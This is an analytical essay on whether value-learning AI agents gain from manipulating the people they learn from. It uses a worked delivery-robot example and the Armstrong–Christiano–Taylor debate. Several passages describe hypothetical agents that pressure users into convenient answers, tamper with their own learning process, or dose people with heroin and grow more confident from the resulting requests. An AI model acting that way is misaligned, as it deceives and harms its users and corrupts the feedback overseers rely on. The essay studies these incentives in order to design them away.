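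The decision depends on how the value of the robot's best delivery varies with its belief. If the robot assigns probability *p* to home, a home delivery is worth 10*p* and an office delivery 6(1 − *p*), and the robot picks whichever is worth more. The value of the best delivery therefore follows a V-shaped curve. It starts at 6 when the robot is sure of the office, falls to 3.75 when *p* is 0.375 and the two deliveries are equally good, and rises to 10 when the robot is sure of home.

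*Learning values versus indifference* uses a curve of this kind to explain why an agent would want both to learn its values and to manipulate them. The agent gains from learning because the curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. At 0.6 the robot's best delivery is worth 6, but if it first finds out the truth, it moves to one end of the curve or the other and averages 8.4. The agent gains from manipulation because the ends have different heights, so if it can choose where it ends up, it will choose the end worth 10.

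Armstrong considered adding a compensating reward to make the two ends equal, but found many problems with it and could not get it to work. A related scheme, in *Proper value learning through indifference*, compensates an agent in utility whenever its values change, so that it gains nothing by manipulating them. But *Learning values versus indifference* points out that an agent compensated this way also has no reason to protect the learning process.

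The Bayesian robot needs no compensation, even though its curve still ends at 6 and 10. A report can spread its belief out around 0.6, but it cannot shift the average towards 1. Because the curve is convex, this spread never lowers the expected value, so getting a report is at least as good as getting none, provided that getting it does not itself reduce the payoff. Asking and pressing both produce a report, so a complete argument must also compare the two.

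### Why distorting a report does not pay

Suppose that the robot takes first action *a*, hears report *r*, and then chooses the delivery *b* that is best given its posterior. The value of that delivery, u(θ, b), is the entry in the original delivery table. If the robot weights its best result after each report by the probability of the report, the denominator in Bayes' theorem cancels again, and the value of the first action is

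W(a) = Σ max Σ P(θ) × p(r | θ, a) × u(θ, b)

where the outer sum runs over reports, the maximum is over deliveries, and the inner sum runs over preferences.

If the robot had to choose without hearing the report, it would have to pick a single delivery for every case, so it would add up the same numbers over reports first and then take one maximum. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, since a robot that can choose separately after each report can always make the same choice every time. The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967 as a proof that free information never lowers a decision maker's expected utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) finds another early version in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

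The argument uses the idea of garbling to compare two reports. A report *r′* is a *garbling* of *r* if someone who knew only *r*, and not the person's preference, could produce *r′* by a fixed random procedure. Mild pressure garbles the truthful answer by leaving "home" unchanged and changing "office" to "home" with probability 1/2. Hard pressure changes "office" to "home" every time.

A garbling can never be worth more than the original report. A robot that hears the original could run the random procedure itself, ignore everything except the result, and do exactly as well as a robot that hears only the garbled version. It also has the option of using what it heard. In symbols, let g(r′ | r) be the probability that the procedure turns *r* into *r′*, and let S(r, b) stand for the inner sum in the formula for W(a). Then

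Σ max Σ g(r′ | r) × S(r, b) ≤ Σ Σ g(r′ | r) × max S(r, b) = Σ max S(r, b)

The left side is the value of the garbled report, with the outer sum over *r′* and the inner sum over *r*. The right side is the value of the original report. The final step holds because the probabilities g(r′ | r) add up to 1 for any *r*.

The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse in the early 1950s. If one report is at least as valuable as a second in every decision problem, then the second is a garbling of the first.

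A truthful and complete answer reveals θ, so every other report about θ is a garbling of that answer. Nothing the robot could do to the user's words can therefore beat asking a truthful user, unless asking costs more. The full results for the example are:

| Robot's first action | Report-defined robot expects | Bayesian robot expects | User of the Bayesian robot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in person | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
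| Press mildly | 9.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Press hard | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay away | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The figure of 7.2 is an average over two cases. The Bayesian robot hears "home" with probability 0.8, gives home a probability of 0.75 and goes there, for an expected value of 7.5. With probability 0.2 it hears "office", which only a user who wants the office would say, and earns 6. The average is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2. More generally, if pressure sways a fraction *s* of the users who want the office, pressing is worth 8.4 + 1.6*s* to the report-defined robot and 8.4 − 2.4*s* to the Bayesian robot, so the Bayesian robot has less to gain from pressure that is more effective.

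*Value learners and wireheading* suggests testing designs of this sort by imagining that the AI has a magic button that rewrites human brains, and asking whether it expects to benefit from pressing it. If the button only makes the user say "home", the report-defined robot expects to gain 1.6 from pressing it. The Bayesian robot expects to lose 2.4 if someone else presses it before the robot has asked its question.

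A Bayesian robot also has no incentive to use the random device. If it knows how the device works, it ignores the device's answer, delivers to the home, and expects a value of 6. The report-defined robot valued using the same device as highly as asking.

These results show that pressing is never better as a source of evidence, but not that it is worse than every alternative. Pressing hard and staying away are both worth 6, so a robot that could not ask would have no preference between them. If pressing also saved the robot 3 points' worth of energy, it would score 9 and beat asking. The robot would then press the user to save energy, expecting to learn nothing from the answer.

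When neither report is a garbling of the other, there is no general answer to which is worth more. Suppose the robot can ask only at the user's front door, where half the users who want the office say "home", or at the user's desk, where half the users who want home say "office". Asking at the door is worth 7.2, the same as under mild pressure. Asking at the desk is worth 6, because so many of the "office" answers come from people who want home that the robot would deliver to the home whatever the user said. If a correct office delivery were worth 10 and a correct home delivery 6, the desk would be slightly better, by 5.8 to 5.6. In the original example, then, the robot asks where people are too ready to say "home", the easier preference to satisfy. It does so because the answers there are more useful, though an observer could easily mistake the choice for manipulation.

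### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's argument depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls his general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes. Skyrms identifies several of these conditions and gives examples of how they can fail.

Observing must not alter the thing observed. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, so it is useless when he needs it. The delivery robot would fail in the same way if it pressured the user and this changed where the user wanted the item.

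The decision maker must also expect to use the information well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then always picks the worst option. Someone who expects to do this has good reason to avoid information. The robot that hid from its user at lunch was in much the same position, because its future self, once corrected, would choose badly by the standard of its current goal. The static objective removes this conflict, because the robot judges its later choice by what it will know at the time.

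Good's theorem also depends on how an agent reasons about its own actions. In *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an act partly by what the act indicates about the world, even if the act doesn't cause what it indicates. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem fails for such agents. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box and leave another that visibly contains $1,000. She now offers to let you look inside the closed box before you choose. An evidential reasoner will presumably refuse, because it expects that it would take both boxes after looking, whatever it saw, and it treats that as evidence that the closed box is empty.

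Something similar could happen to a preference learner. Suppose a manufacturer ships its pushier robots mainly to people who want home delivery. A robot that reasons evidentially might treat its own decision to press as a sign that its user wants home delivery. The decision does not affect the user's preference, but P(θ | a) no longer equals P(θ), so the first step of the derivation fails. Christiano's condition that the agent's actions must not cause the preference is enough only if the agent does not treat its own choice as evidence about that preference.

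London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give some reason to think that a theorem about facts can also apply to values. They prove that, under quite general conditions, it has positive expected utility for agents who are unsure of their own values to clarify them before acting. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and see no advantage in dividing it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The result requires something close to conservation of expected evidence, in that an agent may expect its judgements to change but not in any particular direction. However, it concerns people or machines that reflect on their own values, not a machine that questions someone else.

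### Christiano's dilemma

So far, the robot has correctly understood how pressure affects people, but Armstrong suspected that a robot with a mistaken understanding would manipulate its user. Christiano replied with a dilemma. Suppose designers wrongly specify a model in which people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does. Suppose also that the robot could easily make someone say so, and that death is easier to provide than the alternative.

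Christiano argued that if the AI takes the forced statement at face value, it must have failed to recognise its own part in producing it. It would then not expect its action to change what the person says, so it would have no reason to take that action. If it does recognise its influence, it will discount the statement and gain nothing from forcing it. Christiano saw no possibility in between, and wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior".

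Suppose the delivery robot falsely believes that its user always tells the truth, even under pressure. It forecasts that a user under hard pressure will say "home" with probability 0.6 and "office" with probability 0.4, which makes pressing worth 8.4, the same as asking. If pressing lowers the payoff at all, the robot asks. If it presses for some other reason, the user says "home" and the robot becomes certain that home is right, though it may well be wrong. The false belief can therefore mislead the robot about the user's preference, but it gives the robot no incentive to press.

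An intermediate error gives the same result. Suppose the robot believes that hard pressure sways a quarter of the users who want the office, when in fact it sways all of them. It expects pressing to be worth 8.4 − 2.4 × 0.25 = 7.8, so it still prefers to ask. The derivation holds even if the robot's model is false, as long as the robot uses the same model to forecast and interpret reports and the preference does not depend on the robot's action. An error in the model can still mislead the robot about which reports are informative and make it serve its user badly, but it does not give the robot a reason to extract an answer merely because that answer is convenient.

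Taylor gave a starker example in the same discussion. An AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. It believes that the person's report of whether they like it will be correct 80% of the time, whether or not the AI has given them any. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who does not, so giving it to the person has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The AI expects to get the same information either way, so it does not give them the drug.

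In reality, someone who has been given heroin may be very likely to ask for more. If the AI administered it and the person then said they liked it, the AI would raise its probability from 0.4 to 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.73. Taylor accepted that an AI could be misled in this way after the event, but argued that it does not foresee this. In advance, it assigns only a 44% chance to the person saying they like heroin, whether or not it gives them the drug.

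Christiano named two exceptions to his argument, though he did not expect either to occur. Designers might tell the agent directly how to update on what it observes, instead of giving it a model of how the observations arise. Or they might specify a model in which the agent's actions affect what the user prefers.

The report-defined robot follows direct instructions for updating instead of a Bayesian model. Christiano illustrated the difference with the assumption that anything people say about their preferences is true. In a Bayesian model, this means people's words always match their fixed preferences, so the robot believes nobody can make them say anything false and has no reason to press them. As an instruction to accept whatever people say, the same assumption doesn't limit what the robot may expect them to say under pressure, so it can foresee that pressure will make them say "home"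 and still accept the word as true.

Armstrong had said earlier that he was avoiding the Bayesian approach because he had not seen a decent version of it. Christiano partly agreed, since it is very difficult to specify how observations relate to preferences, and he doubted that anyone could construct a good enough model. But he considered this a separate objection. He wrote that both inverse reinforcement learning and Armstrong's own proposals assumed such a model was available, and that a critic who thought it was not should attack that assumption directly.

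### Direct learning and causal diagrams

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without calculating any probabilities. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which represent a decision problem as points connected by arrows. The points stand for the agent's decisions, its rewards, and other features of the world. An arrow from one feature to another means that the first may affect the second, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

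Two rules connect such a diagram to an agent's incentives. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If every path from that thing to a reward passes through another of the agent's decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. These rules can only be used to rule out incentives, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

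Everitt and colleagues apply these rules to *direct learning*, their name for the design in which the agent's reward depends on the user's true preference and the user's reports serve only as data about it. They count assistance games as an example. The agent cannot influence the preference, because no arrow leads there from its actions. It can influence the reports, and three assumptions determine why it might want to:

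- The reports are private to the agent, so they do not affect the rest of the world directly. The delivery robot would violate this if a smart lock overheard the word "home" and opened the front door. The robot would then have a reason to elicit the word whatever the user wanted, simply to get in.
- The user's preference does not affect how the rest of the world develops, so a report about the preference is not also a clue about something else. This would fail if users who wanted a home delivery tended to go home early and leave the door open. The robot might then want more informative reports partly to learn about doors.
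- The reward does not depend on the reports themselves. A robot that earned a bonus whenever its user said something pleasant would violate this, and so would a medical system that earned its reward for operating on patients who had said "yes".

Under these assumptions, the user's word can affect the robot's reward only by affecting where the robot chooses to deliver, and it gives information only about the user's preference. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a direct learner's only reason to influence the user's reports is to make them more informative about that preference. Pressing makes them less informative, so the robot has no reason to press.

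A small grid example illustrates the result. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the function, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on two other squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner does best by changing the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as it can, then pursues the right objective. If the grid also contained a source that it knew to be untrustworthy, it would not let that source change its beliefs about what the user wants.

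The causal argument applies to any prior, likelihood model and set of rewards that fit the diagram, however capable the agent is. Armstrong expected rigging to become more likely as agents get better at predicting people, and that is right for a report-defined agent. But a direct learner that satisfies the three assumptions gains no new reason to distort reports as it gets better at predicting them.

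Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent might change the mechanism that turns reports into beliefs, instead of changing the reports. They suggest removing that incentive by having the agent judge its plans by its current learning process, not by whatever process it will have later.

They also explain why direct learning is hard to build. The agent never observes the user's preference or the true reward, so it cannot learn from data within the model how reports depend on preferences. Its designers have to specify that relationship in a likelihood model. One candidate is the common assumption that people act almost rationally to get what they want, but it does not describe reports that the agent has tampered with. The delivery robot discounted the word "home" after hard pressure only because its likelihood model included how pressure affects what people say.

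## Where they part: one model of the person or two

The Bayesian robot gains nothing by pressuring its user because it uses the same model to predict the user's words and to interpret them. In the 2016 exchange under Armstrong's post on assistance games, Taylor concluded that he might have in mind a different kind of agent, one with two models of the person.

The *predictive model*, P(r | a), gives the probability of each report after each action, and preferences do not appear in it. The *interpretive model*, Q, has a prior over preferences, Q(θ), and a likelihood, Q(r | θ, a). The agent uses it to infer what the person wants:

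Q(θ | r, a) = Q(r | θ, a) × Q(θ) ÷ Q(r | a)

The denominator, Q(r | a), is the report's predicted probability under the interpretive model, computed by averaging the likelihood over the prior. The design does not require it to equal P(r | a).

To score an action, the agent takes the probability of each report from P and the value of the result from Q. With a choice of delivery added, Taylor's formula becomes

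score(a) = Σ P(r | a) × max Σ Q(θ | r, a) × u(θ, b)

where the outer sum runs over reports, the maximum is over deliveries *b*, and the inner sum runs over preferences.

Suppose the delivery robot's predictive model has learned from experience that users under pressure always say "home", while its interpretive model assumes every report is true. The two models agree about asking, which still has an expected score of 8.4. Pressing has an expected score of 10, because the user is certain to say "home" and the robot will then be certain that the user wants home. The report-defined robot expected the same result, but this robot has a prior, applies Bayes' theorem, and treats the preference as a fact that its actions cannot change.

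Taylor's heroin example changes in the same way. An AI that used one model, in which people report their liking correctly 80% of the time, valued giving the drug at −1 and withheld it. Suppose the AI also has a separate predictive model, which assigns probability 1 to people saying they like heroin once they have had it. After that report, the interpretive model puts the probability that they like it at 0.73, so giving the drug is worth 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, against 0 for withholding it. The AI would still give the drug if the predictive model assigned that report any probability above about 0.61.

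### Why the average belief can move

Conservation of expected evidence holds because the forecast of a report cancels the denominator in Bayes' theorem. With two models there are two forecasts, and they cancel only if they are equal. The average of the robot's future beliefs is

Σ P(r | a) × Q(θ | r, a) = Q(θ) × Σ [P(r | a) ÷ Q(r | a)] × Q(r | θ, a)

with both sums over reports. If the ratio in square brackets is 1 for every report, the right side reduces to the prior. When the robot presses, P gives "home" a probability of 1 and Q gives it 0.6, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.6 and the average belief in home rises from 0.6 to 1. The robot can gain from any action that brings a welcome report more often than its interpretive model allows for.

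Economists know this effect from studying people who disagree. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, consider two Bayesians, Anne and Bob, who start with different opinions. Anne expects new evidence to leave her own belief unchanged on average, but she may expect it to shift Bob's. Under conditions that always hold when there are only two possibilities, she expects evidence to bring Bob closer to her view, and more informative evidence to bring him closer still. The two-model robot relates to its later self as Anne relates to Bob, because it plans with one set of beliefs and will judge the result with another. But Anne and Bob differ only in their priors and agree on how the evidence arises, whereas the robot's two models differ on how pressure affects what a person says. There is therefore no reason to expect the robot's belief to move towards a better-informed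 one.

A difference in priors is enough for one person to exploit. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project, and his effort equals his estimate of the project's benefit, which may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Her initial estimate is therefore 1.1 and his is 1.7, and each knows that the other disagrees. She expects that a pilot study revealing the true benefit would lower his effort to 1.1 on average, so she commissions one that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is not, his estimate rises to 1.83. She gives this outcome a probability of 0.9, while he gives it 0.6. She therefore expects his effort to average 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8, up from 1.7.

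The politician only chooses the question, without lying or applying pressure. Alonso and Câmara prove that, when there are at least three possible states and the receiver's action equals his expectation, a sender who cares about that action can gain this way for almost every pair of differing priors. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), the receiver is more naive and wrongly treats related facts as independent. The sender uses the correct prior and allows for his mistake, and in some cases she can get the action she wants with certainty.

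The two-model agent contains both the sender and the receiver. Unusually, the sender's payoff is the receiver's own estimate of how well things have turned out.

### How much understanding is enough

Christiano's dilemma allowed no middle case between an agent that overlooks its influence and one that fully accounts for it. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, make his claim precise, although they write about human biases. They describe a person by an updating rule, which turns each signal into a belief, and the person's forecast of their own future beliefs. They ask when both could come from a single model, possibly a false one. The forecast must average to the prior, and the person must expect every belief that the rule produces and no others.

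The robot that presses breaks the averaging condition, because it starts at 0.6 and expects to end at 1. No single model, even a mistaken one, would give it both that forecast and that way of updating. Christiano was therefore right that he could not construct a Bayesian agent of this sort. But he went further in his Arbital essay, claiming that every value-learning set-up has an explicit or implicit joint distribution over observations and the user's utility function. The two-model agent is an exception, because it infers values but no joint distribution describes what it does.

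Once there are two models, the dilemma's two cases become the ends of a scale. The 2016 exchange contains no worked example in between, but the delivery robot can supply one. Let the predictive model remain certain that a user under pressure will say "home". Let the interpretive model assume that pressure sways a user who wants the office with probability λ, and that a user who wants home always says so. At λ = 0 the robot takes the word at face value, and at λ = 1 it fully understands the effect of pressure. After a pressed "home", the probability that the user really wants home is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4λ). The robot delivers there, and pressing scores

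10 × 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4λ) = 6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4λ)

This exceeds the value of asking, 8.4, only when λ is below 2/7 (about 0.29). The table's last column gives the value of pressing to a robot that uses the interpretive model for its forecasts too.

| λ | Belief in home after a pressed "home" | Pressing, two models | Pressing, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
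| 2/7 | 0.84 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |

The row for 0.25 describes the robot that underestimated hard pressure in the discussion of Christiano's dilemma. With one model, it asked, and its user got 8.4. If the only change is an accurate forecaster that makes it better at predicting people, the robot values pressing at 8.6. It therefore presses, and the user gets 6.

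The incentive appears as soon as the predictive model has learned anything about what pressure does. If the interpretive model takes reports at face value and the predictive model gives "home" a probability *q* after pressure, pressing scores 10*q* + 6(1 − *q*), which exceeds 8.4 when *q* exceeds 0.6.

The table also shows that a designer doesn't have to get the interpretive model exactly right for the robot to ask. The true λ in this example is 1, but the robot asks even if its interpretive model sets λ at only 0.3. When that model's λ is between 2/7 and 1, the robot's two models still contradict each other and pressing still shifts its average belief, but the shift is too small to make up for what the robot loses by not learning where an office delivery is wanted.

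Whether partial understanding is enough to stop the robot from pressing depends on the payoffs. If a correct office delivery were worth 1 instead of 6, asking would be worth 6.4, and the robot would press at any λ below about 0.84. If the two deliveries were equally valuable, asking would be worth 10, and pressing could at best tie with it, at λ = 0. The interpretive model has to be most accurate when one preference is far easier to satisfy than the other, which is also when a designer would most want protection.

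### Whether anyone would build it

Taylor told Armstrong that, if her reconstruction of his agent was right, the agent was inconsistent with the research on inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, and that it "looks really weird". As far as she knew, nobody had advocated it as a good way to learn human values.

Christiano agreed that using two models was unusual, since researchers would normally use a single model with values as hidden structure inside it. He also questioned the need for the second model, because an interpretive model that gives the probability of each report for each preference already makes forecasts the agent could plan with. He argued that an agent with a bad interpretive model is bound to perform badly, and that the remedy is to improve that model. Adding a separate predictive model did not sound promising to him.

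The delivery figures support his conclusion but cast some doubt on his reason for it. The robot with λ = 0.25 has a bad interpretive model, yet as long as it plans with that model, it asks its user and delivers to the right place. It performs badly once it gets a second, better model for forecasting. So a designer who cannot repair the interpretive model can make the robot perform worse by improving its forecasts.

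In his reply to Taylor, Armstrong rejected the reconstruction as well. He described an agent that treats people as always rational and can explain anything they do by supposing an odd enough preference. This example shows a wrong model of the person more than two clashing ones. But he defended the division between P and Q, which he called "very different types of objects". In his view, P is only meant to predict what people will do and is useless for finding out what they value, while Q is an assumption for deducing values from behaviour, such as "everything the human does is rational" or "everything the human does is random". He thought a designer needs both to arrive at a reward function, and he expected an agent to consider several versions of Q and update them from observations.

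This only partly answers Christiano's question. Two models can serve different purposes and still describe the same events. If Q gives the probability of each report given each preference, it implies a forecast that may or may not agree with P. The two cannot be compared in this way only if Q is just a rule for turning reports into preferences, which is the first of the two exceptions Christiano had already granted.

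Armstrong's later work makes the same division, which suggests it was more than a slip in a comment thread. In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and colleagues specify a prior over environments, which the agent uses to forecast histories, and a separate learning process, which assigns reward functions to those histories. Their formula for the value of a policy has the same shape as Taylor's score. They call a process uninfluenceable only *given* a particular prior, and the definition requires a single model, in that the process's conclusions could come from updating the same prior the agent uses to forecast. Their gridworld agent that asked neither parent had no such single model. Its forecasts gave the answer "doctor" a probability of 1, but it still scored the money as if "banker" and "doctor" were equally likely.

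The paper uses the division to diagnose faulty designs and does not recommend it. Taylor's remark that nobody had advocated such an agent therefore still holds, as does her point that an assistance game, as its inventors defined it, has one joint model and is not open to this charge. But a system can come to have two models without anyone advocating it, as people seem to. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) gave participants the same signals for two tasks. Participants underreacted to the signals when inferring a hidden state and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes, largely because they used different rules of thumb for each task. The experiment did not involve steering anyone's answers, but it shows that inference and forecasting can follow different rules without anyone designing them that way.

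### What data can correct

Taylor asked Armstrong whether he was worried that her AI's assumptions about people would lead to bad predictions, so that over time the AI would replace those assumptions with some other model. Her question suggests a way an agent could start with one model and end with two.

As Everitt and colleagues pointed out, an agent cannot learn from its data how reports depend on preferences. But it can learn to forecast reports, because it observes them. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a single model that takes all reports at face value and expects six in ten pressed users to say "home". If the robot has blocked the way of ten users, perhaps unintentionally in narrow corridors, and all ten said "home", its model gave that result a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The robot's record clearly shows that the forecast is wrong, but it doesn't include what the ten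 users wanted.

One response is to revise the whole model until its forecasts fit. If λ is unknown in the model, the robot can estimate it. Of the users who are asked, 60% say "home", so if they are truthful, 60% want home. If pressure does not change what users want, the share of pressed users who say "home" should be 0.6 + 0.4λ. The robot sees that all pressed users say "home", so it concludes that λ is 1 and values pressing at 6. Christiano would expect this outcome from a single model with enough freedom, and here the robot needs only ordinary data about reports to reach it.

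The other response is to leave the interpretive model alone and train a separate forecaster. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but their observation gives designers a reason to adopt it, perhaps without meaning to. A forecaster has plentiful data and a clear test of success, and it can keep improving as long as there are new reports to learn from. The designers wrote the interpretive assumption by hand. Changing it changes what the system takes people to want, and no test on the data will tell them whether the change was right. A team that keeps updating the forecaster but freezes the interpretive assumption because it can't test it will have built Taylor's agent. Whether systems trained on human feedback have this structure is an empirical question. The argument so far shows only that designers are under pressure to build them this way.

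The first response also depends on something that the data cannot supply. The robot could work out λ only because it assumed that users tell the truth when asked. Three quite different accounts of its users fit the same record:

| Account of the users | Say "home" when asked | Say "home" when pressed | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% want home; asking gets the truth; pressure sways the rest | 60% | 100% | Ask and obey |
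| All want home; asking gets the wrong answer 40% of the time; pressure gets the truth | 60% | 100% | Always go to the home |
| All want the office; asking gets the wrong answer 60% of the time; pressure always does | 60% | 100% | Always go to the office |

Observing more users of either kind would not help the robot choose between these accounts, because both make the same predictions. Thanks or complaints after the delivery are also reports, so they would help only if the robot assumed something about how they depend on the user's preference. Taylor had raised this difficulty herself, writing that perhaps people like apples, or perhaps they don't and irrationally act as if they do. If they behave the same way in both cases, no amount of data will show which is true.

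Mindermann and Armstrong generalize the point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If an observer doesn't know how rational an agent is, watching everything the agent does is not enough to determine what it wants, even with a preference for simple explanations. A post on inverse reinforcement learning that Owain Evans co-wrote makes the related complaint that machine learning has less to offer for inferring unobserved quantities correctly. The assumptions that designers now write by hand are unlikely to be right by luck because, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the true relationship between people's preferences and behavior is much more complex than any model in current use.

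A commenter on Armstrong's post reported that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped introduce assistance games, was already thinking about an assistant that weighs joint hypotheses about a person's reward function and psychology. Such an assistant would take the first route and would need an assumption from outside the data to choose between the rows of the table.

Data therefore affects the incentive to press the user differently from the risk of misreading them. Conservation of expected evidence requires only that the interpretive model give each report the same probability as the predictive model does, even if the interpretive model is wrong. A robot that uses any one of the three accounts both to forecast reports and to interpret them expects no gain from pressing for a convenient answer, even if it then takes every parcel to the wrong building. Designers could look for the incentive by comparing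 the two models' forecasts for each action, without knowing anyone's preferences. But the comparison has to include actions the agent has never taken, where a capable predictive model that generalises from people's behaviour elsewhere is most likely to forecast better than a hand-written assumption.

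## When the agent's single model of the person is wrong

Suppose the delivery robot again uses only one model of its user, both to make forecasts and to interpret reports. That model can still be false, and hand-written models of people usually are. Christiano argued in 2016 that no such error would lead a Bayesian agent to extract a convenient answer. This is true of a robot that trusts its user too much, and broadly true of one that trusts its user too little, although the user may then be unable to correct it. The argument fails for a robot that assumes its user always acts rationally.

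### Too much trust

A robot that trusts even a pressed answer values pressing and asking equally, at 8.4 points, so a tiny difference can decide which it does. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 fewer points by blocking the user's way in a corridor than by going round to ask politely. It presses the user and delivers to the home. It expects the deliveries to be worth 8.4 points on average, but the user gets only 6. The user loses 2.4 points for the robot's gain of 0.1, and the robot won't notice because it believes every parcel went to the right place.

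To an onlooker, the trusting robot behaves just like the report-defined robot, pestering its user and then making the easier delivery. But the report-defined robot will give up anything less than 1.6 points to press instead of asking, while the trusting robot stops as soon as pressing loses more points than asking. A designer could therefore stop the trusting robot from pressing by adding a small penalty, without repairing its model.

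The AI in Taylor's heroin example also had no motive to steer reports, because it believed they were 80% reliable with or without the drug. But it withheld the drug because its prior that the person likes heroin was only 40%, not because it understood addiction. With a prior of 60%, the expected value of a first dose would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, and the AI would give it. If anyone who has had the drug asks for more, the first request raises the AI's belief that the person likes heroin to 0.86, and a second raises it to 0.96 if the AI counts it as fresh evidence. The AI didn't give the drug in order to produce those requests, but each one makes it more confident in continuing.

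### Too little trust

Now suppose that the user always answers truthfully, but the robot believes that answers are right only 70% of the time. Hearing "office" would raise its belief in the office from 0.4 to 0.61. It would then value an office delivery at about 3.7 and a home delivery at about 3.9, so it would still deliver to the home. Since one answer could not change its plan, the robot has no reason to ask, and the user gets 6 on average. Hearing "office" twice would raise its belief to 0.78 and change its plan, but only if it treated the second answer as new evidence.

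*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case where repetition cannot help, because the person has only one move left. A human and a robot are building a structure from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human will add one more, followed by the robot. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, and it doesn't matter who places which. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

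The robot interprets the human literally, as someone who places blocks as if working alone. A human who wants both blocks at the side has to place one there. A human who wants one of each could start with either, so the robot gives each option a probability of 1/2. If the robot's prior for the two-at-the-side goal is *b*, then after the human places a block at the side its belief in that goal is

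b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

This is as high as the robot's belief can go, however rational it assumes the human to be. For example, a prior of 1/4 rises only to 0.4. For any prior below 1/3, the updated belief stays below 1/2, so the robot places its own block on top and completes the wrong structure. If the human starts on top instead, the robot takes that as proof of the other goal and completes the same wrong structure. The human therefore has no move at this point that leads to the structure they want.

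The threshold of 1/3 is specific to this example and to a single move, but a limit appears whenever the human's best action for the true goal would also be sensible for a rival goal. The robot's caution is a mistake only when the person chose the side block as a signal. If people placed blocks as if working alone, 0.4 would be the right belief.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a *pragmatic* robot, which assumes that the human is trying to communicate. It models a human who foresees how a literal robot would respond. If that human wants one block of each kind, they start on top, because this removes all doubt. The pragmatic robot therefore becomes certain, whatever its prior, that a human who places a block at the side wants both at the side.

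The reasoning depends on delicate assumptions, including that the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always made its best move, a side block would never change its move when the prior was below 1/3, and the human would have no reason to use one as a signal. The more reliable the imagined robot is, the smaller the human's advantage from signalling, and the more rational the human must be to act on that advantage. The optimality proof covers games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the human's reward. The tests were numerical and involved no human participants.

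### Whether to assume that people are signalling

An earlier result seems to count against the pragmatic robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared robots that assume people are teaching them with robots that take behaviour literally. They proved that, in any game with a shared payoff, a teaching person paired with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person paired with a robot that expects teaching. The proof assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and that a teaching person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would.

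The block example shows what is at stake. With a prior of 1/4 for the two-at-the-side goal, the average scores are:

| | Person signals | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.25 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who act as if alone. Half of those who want one block of each kind start at the side, and the robot misreads what they want. The pragmatic robot is still the better choice in this example if more than a third of people signal what they want.

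Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is wrong. This is true in the example, because anyone who learns the convention can get either structure, while a literal robot makes one of them unreachable. But the reply only covers what people could do, and Milli and Dragan were asking how people actually behave.

Their evidence came from an existing experiment with 60 online participants, who moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. The robot that expected teaching inferred the rewards significantly less accurately from the first group than the literal robot did from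 the second. Even with the second group, who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, though that difference was not significant.

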